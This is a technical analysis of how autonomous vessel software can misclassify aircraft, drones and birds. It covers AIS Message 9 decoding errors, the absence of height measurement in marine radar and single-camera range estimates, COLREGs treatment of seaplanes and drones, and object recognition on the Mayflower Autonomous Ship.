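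TCPA = 5/130 hours = 2.3 minutes

With the helicopter's speed misread as 12 knots, the closing speed is 22 knots, and

TCPA = 5/22 hours = 13.6 minutes

The horizontal distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) is zero in both cases. The software classifies the encounter as two power-driven vessels meeting head-on, and the collision rules require each of them to turn to starboard. The autonomous vessel may then turn to avoid a helicopter that would have passed overhead.

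When the paths cross at an angle, the speed error also changes the CPA. In the earlier crossing example, a cargo ship 4 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north was heading west at 12 knots, with a CPA of 0.26 nautical miles and a TCPA of 19 minutes. A helicopter flying west at 120 knots from the same position would produce the same contact if the software used the wrong scale. With the correct speed, the relative velocity is (−120, −10) knots, the CPA is 2.7 nautical miles and the TCPA is 2.1 minutes. The helicopter passes far ahead, but software using the wrong scale calculates a close encounter in which the autonomous vessel must give way.

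This alarm would be brief, because each new report moves the contact much further than the software predicts. If the alarm limit is a CPA of half a nautical mile, the alarm would last about 50 seconds, or five reports, so a system that waits a minute before turning would not turn. In the head-on case, the calculated CPA stays at zero until the helicopter passes, so waiting a minute does not help.

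### Two tables that disagree about speed

Programmers can find conflicting descriptions of how Message 9 encodes speed. The U.S. Coast Guard's *AIS Standard Search and Rescue Aircraft Position Report (Message 9)* gives speed in steps of one knot. The University of New Hampshire's *Search and rescue position report* appears to use tenths. It doesn't state a scale, but it defines speed as a decimal number and gives the highest value as "102.2 knots or higher", which is the limit in ship position reports.

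| Item | U.S. Coast Guard | University of New Hampshire | ITU, 2014 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed steps | 1 knot | Apparently 0.1 knot | 1 knot |
| Highest speed value | 1,022 knots or more | 102.2 knots or more | 1,022 knots or more |
| Altitude value 4,095 | Not available | 4,095 metres or higher | Not available |
| First bit after the time stamp | Type of altitude sensor | Reserved for regional use | Type of altitude sensor |

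Both editions of the ITU text support the U.S. Coast Guard's table. The Coast Guard copied its table from the 2014 edition, so it is not independent evidence, but the ITU text is the standard that equipment makers have to follow. The New Hampshire table also lacks a field for the type of altitude sensor, so it may follow an older edition. Alternatively, somebody may have copied the speed entry from the ship format.

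A decoder built from the New Hampshire table would make the scale error even though it recognised Message 9 correctly and kept the altitude. ITU uses the value 4,095 when an aircraft has no altitude to report, but the decoder would read it as an altitude of more than four kilometres. Software that ignores high-flying aircraft might then discard a helicopter hovering just above the water.

### What happens if software ignores the message number

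A more basic mistake is to apply the ship format to every 168-bit position report. The decoder would still read identity, position and course correctly because those fields occupy the same bits. However, it would report a speed ten times too low and read the altitude as a navigational status and a rate of turn.

Saarinen (2020), in *vdm_t9.rs*, a source file from an open-source AIS decoder, includes a sample Message 9 that shows the effect. The aircraft is just off the Isle of Lewis in Scotland, at 303 metres, flying at 42 knots on a course of 154.5 degrees. Written as a 12-bit number, 303 is 000100101111. The ship format takes the first four bits, 0001, as the navigational status, and 1 means "at anchor". It takes the other eight bits, which make 47, as the rate of turn. Ships encode this as 4.733 times the square root of the rate in degrees per minute, so the rate is

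(47/4.733)² = 99 degrees per minute

The software would therefore report a vessel at anchor, moving at 4.2 knots and turning to starboard at 99 degrees per minute. It would read the heading from the bits that hold the time stamp, which gives 120 degrees in the sample and would give 200 degrees in a report sent ten seconds later.

The status number is the altitude in metres divided by 256, rounded down. Below 256 metres, the aircraft appears to be under way. A helicopter at 600 metres gets status 2, "not under command", and an aeroplane at 1,800 metres gets status 7, "engaged in fishing". Under Rule 18, the autonomous vessel would have to keep clear of either.

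Nonsense of this kind is fairly easy to detect. An altitude of 150 metres, for example, is decoded as a rate of turn of about 500 degrees per minute to port, which no cargo ship can manage. But software that already tolerates bad data might accept some of it. Its designer may have chosen to accept a ship that is "at anchor" and moving at 4 knots, because a ship's navigational status may be out of date. An error in the speed scale alone is harder to detect because every other field is correct.

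### When the software drops the altitude

Software that discards an aircraft's altitude can raise a false collision alarm even when it has the correct speed. The formula for closest point of approach (CPA) treats all positions as points on a flat sea. If a helicopter flies level at 150 metres directly over the autonomous vessel, the formula gives a CPA of zero, although the real distance is 150 metres, ignoring the vessel's height.

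For an aircraft in level flight at height h above the vessel, the closest distance in three dimensions is

CPA₃ = √(CPA² + h²)

Even with this formula, collision software designed to keep ships half a nautical mile apart would sound an alarm at a distance of 150 metres (0.08 nautical miles). The software has to identify the contact as an aircraft so that it does not apply a ship's safety distance to it.

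The altitude field is also a poor basis for deciding what is an aircraft. It may come from a barometric sensor, which calculates height from air pressure, and that changes with the weather. Near sea level, one hectopascal corresponds to about 8 metres. If the altimeter is set to the standard 1,013 hectopascals when the pressure at sea level is 1,033, it reads about 165 metres too low. A helicopter at 150 metres would then have a calculated altitude below zero, but the field has no negative values. Message 9 doesn't include the pressure setting, so the receiver cannot correct the error. A rule such as "treat anything above 50 metres as an aircraft" would miss this helicopter, but the message number would still identify it correctly.

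A hovering helicopter causes a longer-lasting problem than one flying past. A helicopter hovering 3 nautical miles ahead of an autonomous vessel making 10 knots has a speed of zero on either scale, so the speed error makes no difference. Without the altitude, however, the software treats it as a stationary vessel with a CPA of zero and a TCPA of 18 minutes, and the alarm stays on as the autonomous vessel approaches.

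In this case, changing course may well be sensible, because a rescue helicopter usually hovers over something. That may be a person in the water, a liferaft or a small boat, none of which is necessarily transmitting AIS. If the helicopter is lifting people from a ship under way, the COLREGs class that ship as restricted in her ability to manoeuvre. Deleting every Message 9 would avoid the false alarm but lose this information. It is safer for software to keep the helicopter classified as an aircraft, exclude it from the give-way rules, and treat the water below it as possibly containing people or small craft.

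### Checking the speed against the positions

Comparing the positions in successive reports can reveal the speed error. In 10 seconds, a helicopter travels about 620 metres at 120 knots but would travel only 62 metres at 12 knots. If a receiver tracks the helicopter as a ship moving at 12 knots, the position reported 10 seconds later will be about 555 metres beyond the predicted one.

To calculate the speed from two reports, let the latitudes be φ₁ and φ₂ and the longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, all in degrees, and let Δt be the time between them in seconds. Over short distances, the movement in nautical miles is

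north = 60(φ₂ − φ₁)

east = 60(λ₂ − λ₁) cos φ₁

and the speed in knots is

v = 3600 √(north² + east²) / Δt

The ratio of v to the reported speed is about 1 if the message was decoded correctly and about 10 if a Message 9 speed was read in tenths of a knot instead of whole knots.

Position errors matter little at this speed. AIS marks a position as highly accurate if its expected error is 10 metres or less. If both positions are within that limit, the distance between them is wrong by at most 20 metres, which changes the speed calculated over 10 seconds by less than 4 knots. The helicopter's calculated speed is therefore between 116 and 124 knots, far from 12. The check also works at the 2-second interval that aircraft use while turning, when the helicopter moves 123 metres at 120 knots but would move only 12 metres at 12 knots. It becomes unreliable below about 5 knots, where 20 metres of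 position error can hide the difference between the two scales.

Software that calculates speed from successive position reports must use the actual time between them. If it misses one message and uses the usual 10-second interval, it calculates 240 knots for a helicopter flying at 120. The time stamp in the message gives only the second within the minute, so the receiver needs its own clock to distinguish a 10-second gap from a 70-second one.

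A contact can fail the check because it is an aircraft, because two ships share an identity number, or because a ship reports a false position. The pattern of the jumps helps to distinguish these causes. A scale error consistently gives a ratio close to 10, and the contact moves in the direction of its reported course. When two ships share a number, the jumps are usually not closely related to either ship's course.

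The collision calculation can be used for a similar check. When two vessels hold their course and speed, TCPA falls by one minute every minute. In the head-on example, it falls from 13.6 to 7.7 minutes during the first minute, almost six times the expected rate. Software that compares each new TCPA with the previous one would detect this without calculating any speeds.

Some tracking systems would correct the speed without a special check, because they estimate it from a series of positions and give the reported value little weight. The error matters most in systems that use the reported speed directly, and in the first few seconds after a contact appears, when only one position is available.

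Radar can also expose the error, depending on how the system matches data from its sensors. With NavEYE's settings, the 108-knot difference between the misread AIS report and the helicopter's radar echo gives a mismatch of 36 on speed alone, and the limit is 3. The software would therefore show the helicopter as two contacts, a ship at 12 knots and an unidentified object at 120 knots. If a programmer corrected only the speed scale, the report and the echo would match, and the display would show a single surface vessel travelling at 120 knots.

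### Decoders and autopilots

The speed error should be easiest to prevent in the decoder, the software that turns the received bits into numbers. Saarinen's decoder handles the most important parts of Message 9 correctly. It reads speed in whole knots, keeps the altitude, and treats 4,095 as a missing altitude. It also gives aircraft reports their own data type, so a program can distinguish them from ship reports.

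The decoder has no field for the type of altitude sensor, and the relevant bit ends up inside a number labelled "regional". A barometric altitude would add 128 to that number, which few users are likely to notice. The aircraft data type also shares a simple interface for latitude and longitude. A program that uses only that interface to plot contacts on a chart gets the aircraft's position without its altitude.

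One correct decoder and one table with the wrong scale are too few examples to show how common the error is, but they do show that it depends on which reference a programmer uses. Programmers can easily guard against it by testing a decoder on a message whose correct values are known. Saarinen includes such a test, which checks for a speed of 42 knots and an altitude of 303 metres, so a change that introduced tenths of a knot or dropped the altitude would fail.

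The autopilot may treat an aircraft as a ship even when the AIS message is decoded correctly. The decoder may run on a separate computer that passes contacts to the autopilot in a simpler format. A format designed for avoiding ships might include only identity, position, course, speed and navigational status. Without an altitude or message number, the autopilot would treat a helicopter as a 120-knot ship. If the other computer sends speed in whole knots and the autopilot reads it as tenths of a knot, the scale error also recurs.

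An autopilot might instead accept only ship messages and ignore Message 9. This prevents the misclassification but leaves no record of the aircraft, so if the radar detects the helicopter, the software has no AIS contact to match to the echo. Adding a message number and an altitude to the shared format would avoid both problems. Where the format can't be changed, the identity number is a partial substitute, since numbers for SAR aircraft begin with 111, as in Saarinen's sample (111232511). The prefix is reliable only if the transmitter was programmed correctly, but it needs no extra field and is available from the first report.

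None of these measures helps when the aircraft is not transmitting. The ITU specifies that crews should be able to switch an aircraft's AIS to a silent mode, and most aircraft carry no AIS. The vessel then has only its radar and cameras for identifying a contact as airborne.

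## Aircraft, drones and birds on radar and camera

An autonomous vessel relies on radar and cameras to detect aircraft and drones without AIS, but these sensors also detect birds. Neither sensor normally measures height, so software written for ships places whatever they detect on the sea surface.

### Why marine radar gives no height

A marine radar antenna is a long, shallow bar that turns about a vertical axis. *Radar Navigation*, a chapter from a navigators' handbook, explains that this shape produces a beam that is narrow horizontally and tall vertically. The narrow width lets the radar measure bearing, while the height keeps the beam on the horizon as the vessel rolls and pitches. But the antenna receives echoes from the full height of the beam without separating them, so it cannot distinguish a boat from a helicopter above the same patch of water.

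ITU (2022) lists vertical beam widths of 20 to 26 degrees for X-band radars of the type that IMO requires on ships, and ITU (2000) gave 24 to 30 degrees for S-band. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004) sets no vertical beam width, but it specifies that rolling or pitching by up to 10 degrees should not substantially impair detection. A beam centred on the horizon must be at least 20 degrees tall to cover the horizon at that tilt.

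Suppose the antenna is a metres above the sea and the beam is θ degrees tall and centred on the horizon. An aircraft flying level at height z is inside the beam when its horizontal distance is greater than

d = (z − a) / tan(θ/2)

IMO specifies detection ranges for an antenna at 15 metres. From that height, with a 25-degree beam, an aircraft at 150 metres is inside the beam beyond

d = 135 / tan 12.5° = 609 metres

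| Aircraft height | 20-degree beam | 25-degree beam | 30-degree beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 85 m | 68 m | 56 m |
| 150 m | 766 m | 609 m | 504 m |
| 300 m | 1,616 m | 1,286 m | 1,064 m |
| 1,000 m | 5,586 m | 4,443 m | 3,676 m |

A low aircraft is therefore inside the beam for almost its whole approach. Marine radars detect helicopters in practice. For example, ITU describes a navigation radar with a 25-degree beam that has a mode for guiding helicopters in search operations.

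The beam has no sharp edges, since its stated width covers only the directions in which the radar transmits at least half its peak power. The edges also move with the vessel. If it rolls 10 degrees, the upper edge of a 25-degree beam rises to 22.5 degrees on one side and drops to 2.5 degrees on the other. The aircraft flying at 150 metres is then inside the beam at distances beyond 330 metres on the raised side and beyond 3.1 kilometres on the lowered side. Between those distances, its echo can strengthen and fade with each roll, and the tracker may start several short tracks for one aircraft. Reflections from the sea add to the fading by splitting the beam into stacked lobes with weak gaps between them.

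The measured range barely helps to determine an aircraft's height. Radar measures the straight-line distance to the aircraft, which at the upper edge of a 25-degree beam is only 2.4% longer than the distance along the water. For the aircraft at 609 metres, the difference is 15 metres, less than the range error IMO allows, which is at least 30 metres.

When the aircraft passes above the beam, the radar loses it close to the vessel. IMO requires radars to raise an alert when they lose a tracked target and to mark its last position on the display. An officer on the bridge can look up and see why the target was lost. Small boats also disappear among the wave echoes near a vessel, where these echoes are usually strongest, so software that treats every contact lost at close range as an aircraft could mistake a boat for one.

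### Which airborne contacts become tracks

IMO's radar standard is for detecting "other surface craft, obstructions and hazards", and its required tracking speeds suit that purpose. Radars for ships that travel at up to 30 knots must track targets with relative speeds of up to 100 knots, and radars for faster ships must track targets at up to 140 knots. The helicopter in the earlier head-on example closes at 130 knots, so the standard does not require radars for slower ships to track it, although many may do so.

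The helicopter in that example also passes overhead after only 2.3 minutes. IMO expects a tracker to show a target's motion trend within one minute and a full prediction within three, so the tracker may not have a full prediction by then. Slow aircraft give the tracker more time, so a hovering helicopter or a drone at 20 knots is more likely to produce a steady track that looks like a ship's.

According to *Radar Navigation*, a well-tuned X-band radar can detect a single bird in a calm sea. Assali, Bez and Tremblay (2017), in *Seabird distribution patterns observed with fishing vessel's radar*, analysed 37,333 radar images from a tuna-fishing vessel in the Indian Ocean. Every image contained seabird echoes, with a median of 34 and a maximum of 292 within 30 kilometres. The IMO requires a radar to track at least 20 targets on ships under 500 gross tonnage, 30 on ships under 10,000, and 40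 on larger ships. If the tracker had accepted every seabird echo, the median image would have exceeded the minimum for ships under 10,000 gross tonnage.

That count overstates the problem for an ordinary vessel, because the fishing crew had tuned their radar to find birds. It also misses birds at close range, where clutter hid everything within a median of 7 kilometres of the vessel. The researchers could separate boats from birds fairly easily, since boats gave larger, less rounded echoes and moved more slowly. But other vessels were rare there, and those they saw were fishing vessels, which are easier to tell from birds than a small plastic dinghy would be.

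*Autonomous Radar Ornithology*, from ERI, an environmental research institute in Scotland, describes software that automatically tracks birds in X-band radar images. The software reconstructed more than 34,000 flight paths from data collected at a tidal test site in Orkney. It had more trouble tracking birds in heavy clutter and birds that flew erratically, for example while feeding. A bird flying straight to its colony is therefore more likely than a feeding bird to resemble a boat on a steady course.

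### How a camera places a drone on the water

A single camera can estimate distance if the software assumes that the object is floating. Like NavEYE's rougher distance measure, the estimate depends on how low the object sits in the image. Let the camera be at height h, and let the bottom of the object be at height z and horizontal distance R. On a flat sea, the angle δ between the horizon and the bottom of the object satisfies

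tan δ = (h − z) / R

The software does not know z and sets it to zero, so its estimated range is

R_est = h / tan δ

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

R_est = hR / (h − z)

For a floating object, z is zero and the estimate is correct. For a drone 5 metres above the water and 100 metres away, seen from a camera at 10 metres, the estimate is 10 × 100 / 5 = 200 metres. The error grows quickly as the drone approaches the height of the camera:

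| Drone height | Estimated range when the true range is 100 m |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 100 m |
| 2 m | 125 m |
| 5 m | 200 m |
| 8 m | 500 m |
| 9 m | 1,000 m |

The software always overestimates the distance to a drone that is below the camera. If the drone flies level, the software scales up its relative position and relative velocity by the same factor. For the drone at 5 metres, the calculated CPA and closing speed are both twice the true values, but the TCPA is correct. The track is smooth and consistent, with no sign of an error.

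A drone at the camera's height appears on the horizon, and its estimated range is infinite. Above that height, the line of sight to the drone never meets the water, and the formula gives a negative range. A drone 15 metres up and 100 metres away comes out at −200 metres, which would be behind the camera. If the software discards this result, the camera provides no contact. Replacing it with the maximum range would create a false contact that looks like a distant ship on the drone's bearing, and dropping the minus sign would create a nearby one.

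Small errors in the camera's angle have a similar effect. From a camera 10 metres above the water, a boat 500 metres away is only 1.15 degrees below the horizon. If the software is wrong about the vessel's pitch by half a degree, it places the boat at about 350 or 890 metres, depending on the direction of the error. An object flying 4.4 metres above the water at the same distance as the boat would also be placed at about 890 metres, so a range that looks too long does not prove that an object is flying.

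Kiefer, Quan and Zell (2025), in *Approximate Supervised Object Distance Estimation on Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, tested this method from small craft. Its mean error was 35.2 metres, and 40% of its estimates were outliers. They also trained a neural network to estimate distance from each object's appearance, which reduced the mean error to 14.9 metres and the outliers to 12%. The 14.9-metre mean is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by distance, in which the network's error for boats was 18.2 metres within 100 metres and 74.6 metres between 400 and 500 metres. The network may still be the more accurate method, but its error at useful distances is probably larger than 14.9 metres.

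A trained network can learn the assumption behind the floating-object formula from its examples, even though it does not apply the formula itself. Kiefer and colleagues checked their distances against buoys and docked boats at charted positions. The competition data in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025) used the distance between the camera's vessel and charted buoys. Neither set of measured distances included an object in flight, so the results cannot be used to tell how far away these networks would place a drone.

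The assumption that an object is on the water persists because it is useful and nearly always true for ships. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026), which covers how an autonomous vessel finds its own position near land, treats the average water surface as a reference plane and uses the horizon to measure the vessel's tilt. The error comes from applying that plane to an object without first establishing that the object is on the water.

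### Filtering by speed or by the horizon

The simplest filter treats any contact above a speed limit, say 50 knots, as an aircraft. This removes a helicopter in transit but keeps a hovering one and most small drones. It also removes real vessels, since IMO's radar standard covers craft that travel at up to 70 knots. Lowering the limit to catch birds removes even more vessels. *Radar study of seabirds and bats on windward Hawai'i* (1997) reports an average speed of 61 kilometres an hour (33 knots) for 524 seabird echoes, and many motor boats and some ferries are faster than that.

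A horizon mask removes camera detections that lie entirely above the horizon. It has to test the bottom of each detection, because the masts and upper decks of nearby ships also rise above the horizon. The mask removes a helicopter at 150 metres but not a drone flying lower than the camera, which appears against the water like a boat. Mounting the camera higher reduces the range error for a drone at a given height, but it also puts more drones below the horizon. Wołejsza, Koszelew and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of the Image Processing System in Real Conditions*, tested a camera 24 metres above the sea on a ferry. A drone at 20 metres appears below the horizon from that height, and the range formula for floating objects would place it at six times its true distance. Their system's five classes were ship, yacht, iceberg, whale and container, so it had no correct label for a drone.

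On a small vessel, the mask can also remove boats. If the camera is 2 metres above the water and another boat rises on a 3-metre wave, the boat's waterline is higher than the camera and appears above the horizon. An error in the measured pitch can also make a distant boat appear above the horizon. Requiring a detection to stay above the horizon for several seconds before the mask removes it would help with both problems, but some aircraft would remain in the collision calculation during that time.

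### Adding sensors that measure height

Some radars, such as the one *USVTrack* (2025) describes on an uncrewed boat, measure vertical angle as well as range and bearing. This radar covers 45 degrees vertically and resolves differences in elevation of less than 1 degree, or about 3.5 metres in height at its maximum range of 200 metres in the mode used. That is enough to distinguish many drones from boats, but a drone closing at 30 knots covers the 200 metres in 13 seconds. If the radar's view is centred on the horizon, it reaches at most 77 metres above the antenna, so a helicopter at 150 metres would be outside its view.

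Lidar also measures height, but over an even shorter distance. On the uncrewed vessel in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026), the lidar was reliable to 50 metres, while the ordinary radar covered 50 to 1,612 metres. At 10 knots, a vessel travels 50 metres in about 10 seconds.

ITU describes longer-range equipment, including shipborne tracking radars with beams 1 degree tall and radars that uncrewed aircraft use to avoid other aircraft, which have warning distances of 2.5 to 20 kilometres. Heights just above the water would still be hard to measure with these radars, because 1 degree spans 87 metres at a distance of 5 kilometres and echoes reflected from the sea disturb the measured angle. Such a radar could identify a helicopter flying at a height of 150 metres much more reliably than a drone at 5 metres.

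Stereo cameras can estimate an object's range without assuming that it is floating, by comparing its position in two images. Suppose the cameras are 1 metre apart and each has the focal length of NavEYE's camera, about 1,572 pixels. An object 100 metres away shifts by 16 pixels between the images, so a one-pixel error changes the estimated range by 6 or 7 metres. At 1 kilometre the shift is only 1.6 pixels, and the same error gives a range of either 610 metres or 2.7 kilometres. Kiefer and colleagues cite tests on road images in which stereo performed poorly beyond about 100 metres, and note that water and sky have few features to match between images.

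A single thermal camera may show a helicopter's hot engine at night, but it does not solve the height problem either, because it measures only direction and the same range formula applies. It also captures limited detail. On a typical thermal camera with a 60-degree view, a half-metre drone 100 metres away is about three pixels wide.

Many aircraft broadcast their position and altitude, and a vessel can carry a receiver for these signals. A received signal is good evidence that a contact is an aircraft, but a missing signal does little to identify it, because birds, most small drones and some crewed aircraft do not transmit. Collision-avoidance radars on uncrewed aircraft are meant to detect what ITU calls "non-cooperative" aircraft, which lack such transmitters.

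A cheaper approach is to combine the radar's range with the camera's angle. If both have detected the same object, its height is

z = h − R tan δ

with δ negative when the object is above the horizon. For example, if the radar gives a range of 2 kilometres and a camera at 10 metres sees the object 4 degrees above the horizon, the object is at about 150 metres. A half-degree error in pitch changes this by only 17 metres, so the object is clearly flying. The same error would hide the height of a drone 5 metres up at that range, but at 100 metres it changes the result by less than a metre.

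This method depends on matching the right echo to the right image. For example, a gull might be 100 metres away and 15 metres above the water, on the same bearing as a ship 2 kilometres away. If the software matches the gull's image to the ship's echo, it calculates a height of 110 metres and classifies the ship as an aircraft. A filter that deletes aircraft would then delete the ship. Matching can also discard evidence of height. NavEYE, for instance, counts a difference between the camera's distance measure and the radar's as evidence against a match, although an object in the air would be expected to produce a large difference.

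### Seaplanes, wing-in-ground craft and low drones

Knowing a contact's exact height is not enough to tell whether the collision rules (COLREGs) cover it. Chuah and Movaghar (2021) point out in *Shore to Ship Drones* that the COLREGs count both seaplanes and wing-in-ground (WIG) craft as vessels. A WIG craft has wings and flies just above the water, supported by the air compressed beneath it. Rule 18 requires a seaplane on the water, in general, to keep well clear of all vessels and avoid impeding them. A WIG craft has the same duty when taking off, landing or flying near the surface.

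IMO sorts WIG craft into three types. Type A can operate only close to the surface. Type B can climb temporarily to 150 metres, for example to clear an obstacle, and Type C can climb higher. Under an agreement between IMO and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a Type C craft counts as an aircraft during sustained flight above 150 metres and as a vessel the rest of the time. A ship's radar cannot detect when the craft crosses that height.

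Chuah and Movaghar argue that a drone flying low over the water could also count as a vessel, although the conventional view is that only aviation rules apply to drones. They reason that drones, like seaplanes and WIG craft, operate both near the water and well above it, and that low drones share space with ships. The tallest ships exceed 70 metres, while Singapore limits some drones to 200 feet (61 metres) and the United Kingdom and the United States to 400 feet (122 metres). Chuah and Movaghar treat 150 metres as a guide and would also consider the height of nearby ships.

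The wording of the rule is a serious problem for this argument. A vessel has to be usable for transport "on water", and a delivery drone that would sink if it landed there does not obviously qualify. The definition names seaplanes and WIG craft but not drones. The dispute has limited practical importance for the autonomous vessel, because Chuah and Movaghar conclude that the drone should always keep clear of the ship, whichever side it approaches from. Whether or not a drone counts as a vessel, software should not rely on the ordinary crossing rule to govern the encounter.

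Seaplanes also show why the direction of a classification error matters. If the software labels a seaplane on the water as a motor boat, the vessel may give way when the seaplane should have kept clear, which can cause confusion. But the label is nearly right, because Rule 18 requires the seaplane to follow the ordinary steering rules once a risk of collision exists. If the software instead labels the seaplane as an aircraft and deletes it, an unseen obstacle remains in the water.

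### What a filter can remove by mistake

A landing seaplane is likely to trigger several filters at once. Suppose one lands 1 kilometre from a vessel whose camera is 10 metres above the water. It flies across the camera's view, and its floats descend from 9 metres to the water in nine seconds. The floating-object formula gives a range of 10 kilometres at the start and 1 kilometre at the end, so the seaplane appears to approach at about 1,900 knots. A speed filter therefore rejects it just as it becomes a vessel on the water.

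If the software has also deleted the radar track, it has to start a new one. IMO allows a tracker three minutes to produce a full prediction, and in that time a vessel moving at 10 knots reaches a seaplane that has stopped half a nautical mile ahead. If the software instead kept the old track and labelled it "airborne", it could return the track to the collision calculation as soon as the seaplane slowed down near the surface.

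A hovering helicopter may indicate that there are people in the water. If a camera shows the helicopter and the software deletes its radar echo as airborne, it can also delete the echo of their liferaft, because the helicopter and the raft can produce a single echo. A helicopter hovering 30 metres above a liferaft is exactly as far as the raft from an antenna 15 metres above the water. Even when the helicopter is at a height of 150 metres and both are 1 kilometre away horizontally, their ranges differ by only 9 metres, and IMO requires radar to separate objects on the same bearing only when their ranges differ by 40 metres.

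Birds can also lead software to discard a boat. Assali and colleagues cite observations of seabirds flying towards fishing boats from at least 7 kilometres away. A flock may therefore have a small boat beneath it, and a filter that removes the whole cluster of echoes could remove the boat as well.

As with rescue helicopters, the software can keep other airborne contacts on its tracking list but exempt them from the give-way rules, as long as it keeps checking whether they have landed. This uses tracking capacity, which may be as low as 20 radar targets on a small ship. Among feeding birds, the software would still have to drop some contacts, and distant ones moving away are the safest to drop first.

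## The Mayflower Autonomous Ship and its fixed list of objects

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship is a 15-metre uncrewed trimaran that crossed the Atlantic in 2022. ProMare, a non-profit marine research organisation, led the project with IBM as its main technology partner, and Marine AI built the navigation software. The ship's image-recognition models stayed fixed during the voyage, so, like most camera classifiers, they could identify only the types of object they had been trained on beforehand.

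The voyage covered about 3,490 miles in 40 days, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Completes Atlantic Crossing in Canada* (2022). Mechanical failures forced a two-week stop in the Azores, and the crossing ended with a tow into Halifax. The ship reached its original destination of Plymouth, Massachusetts, on 30 June, as WBUR's *Crewless robotic Mayflower ship reaches Plymouth Rock* (2022) reported.

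Public accounts of how the ship recognised objects come almost entirely from the project's staff and from IBM, its sponsor. The Daily Herald's *Autonomous Mayflower reaches American shores* quotes a claim that the autonomous system "worked perfectly, flawlessly", but none of the accounts gives a full list of object classes or an error rate.

### From six cameras to a hazard map

Don Scott, who led the software work, described the system in an interview with Cuomo (2021) on IBM's website. The ship combined video from six cameras with AIS, radar, a depth sounder, weather reports and charts to produce a "hazard map" of safe and unsafe areas. The radar had a range of 2.5 nautical miles, according to Ingenia's *The Mayflower sails again*.

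A rule engine then applied the COLREGs. The team used IBM's Operational Decision Manager, which banks use to approve loans, because it follows fixed rules and records the reason for each decision. The engine usually handles one other vessel at a time, according to the marine contractors' trade association IMCA (2021). The "AI Captain", the program that chose the course and speed, weighed the engine's recommendation against the camera images and the weather. A separate Safety Manager checked its decisions, according to IBM's *Sea change*.

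The software also used an object's class to predict its movement. Brett Phaneuf, the project's director, says in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship* that the vessel manoeuvres very differently around a container ship than around a jet ski. The software estimated how suddenly each object might move and drew a no-go zone around it. (The project calls this zone a CPA, but it is a safety margin, not the passing distance given by the CPA formula.) A wrong class could therefore make the zone too small, even if it did not change which vessel had to give way.

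Scott told Cuomo that the team did no retraining at sea because it did not want to introduce new behaviour during a crossing. The team could still send new models from shore. The satellite link carried at most 200 kilobits per second and sometimes only 6, according to Digital Trends' *IBM’s A.I. Mayflower ship is crossing the Atlantic*. At those speeds, sending a 20-megabyte model (an illustrative size) would take between 13 minutes and more than 7 hours.

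### What the developers chose to recognise

The team concentrated on types of ship and on what Scott calls "low observable marine objects", such as lobster pots and floating debris. It was "not too focused on identifying different types of birds". This is a reasonable priority, since gulls, unlike lobster pots, will move out of the way.

Andy Stanford-Clark, IBM's chief technology officer for the UK and Ireland, told Digital Trends that gulls came so close to the lens that they looked like enormous obstacles, and that the ship had to be instructed to ignore them. A gull with a 1.2-metre wingspan, 3 metres from the camera, fills the same angle as a 100-metre ship at 250 metres. In Seapower's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship to Attempt Second Ocean Crossing With AI Captain*, another IBM executive, Ray Spicer, includes gulls among the objects that the system learned to recognise. Both accounts could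 be true if the software had a single class for all gulls. Ignoring gulls is safe only when the classifier identifies them correctly, because a distant white sail labelled as a gull would disappear from the hazard map.

IBM puts the number of training images at more than one million, while Ingenia puts it at 2.5 million. Kahn (2021), in *An autonomous Mayflower aims to prove A.I.’s captain skills*, reports that some came from cameras that Scott's team installed around Plymouth Harbour. Even a million harbour images may include few of the objects that a ship meets in mid-ocean. Spicer said that if the system did not recognise something, the team could look at the camera image and teach it the right answer. This mainly helps with later encounters.

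The first crossing attempt, in 2021, tested the classifier very little. Phaneuf told Kahn that the ship travelled 500 miles offshore without coming within 10 miles of another vessel. IBM's *The Mayflower Autonomous Ship Project* (2021) nevertheless reports that the AI Captain showed on that voyage that it could identify and avoid hazards. The hazards may have been debris or traffic near the coast, but IBM gives no count of hazards or mistakes.

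### An unlit sailing boat at night

Phaneuf and Scott described one close encounter on the podcast Smart Talks with IBM, in an episode identified at the end as a paid advertisement from IBM. A sailing boat came towards the Mayflower head-on at night, with no lights and no radar reflector. They thought its crew were probably asleep with the autopilot on. The Mayflower changed course and avoided the boat, but they did not say how far apart the two vessels passed.

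Detecting the boat at all was useful, but the developers did not say which sensor detected it. If the radar detected it at its full range of 2.5 nautical miles, and the boat was approaching head-on at 5 knots while the Mayflower was moving at 7, the ship had 12.5 minutes to respond.

The encounter is weaker evidence that the ship could classify what it detected, because the ship should have changed course whether it classified the boat as a sailing vessel, a motor boat or debris. The yacht crossing from port in the earlier example would have been a harder test.

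### How a classifier handles an object outside its list

Suppose a classifier knows only fishing boats, cargo ships and sailing boats, and its camera sees a half-sunken shipping container. For each class k, the classifier estimates a likelihood P(x | k), which is how often objects of that class produce an image like this one, x. It combines this with the prior P(k), which is how common the class is, using Bayes' rule:

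P(k | x) = P(x | k) P(k) / Σⱼ P(x | j) P(j)

The denominator sums over every class on the list, so the probabilities always add up to 100%. The table shows the result for equal priors, first with three classes and then with a fourth called "unknown".

| Class | Likelihood | Probability, three classes | Probability with "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat | 0.02 | 77% | 9% |
| Cargo ship | 0.001 | 4% | 0.4% |
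| Sailing boat | 0.005 | 19% | 2% |
| Unknown | 0.2 | – | 88% |

With three classes, the answer is "fishing boat" at 77%, although only 2% of fishing boats would look like this. If all three likelihoods were 40 times higher (0.8, 0.04 and 0.2), the answer would still be 77%. The percentage measures how well one class fits compared with the others, but not whether any of them fits well. Liu and colleagues recommend passing uncertainty in general to the planner, but passing on this percentage would not reveal that all three classes fit poorly.

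Neural networks commonly give each class k a score z_k and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, e^(z_k) / Σⱼ e^(z_j). Lowering every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Adding "unknown" gives a better answer here, but the result depends on the prior and likelihood assigned to it, and both are hard to estimate. If the prior for "unknown" is 1% and the other classes share the rest equally, "fishing boat" is again the most probable class at 62%, against 19% for "unknown". "Unknown" ranks first only if its prior exceeds about 3%. Its likelihood is even harder to estimate, because developers can estimate the 0.02 from pictures of fishing boats but have no representative collection of everything they left out.

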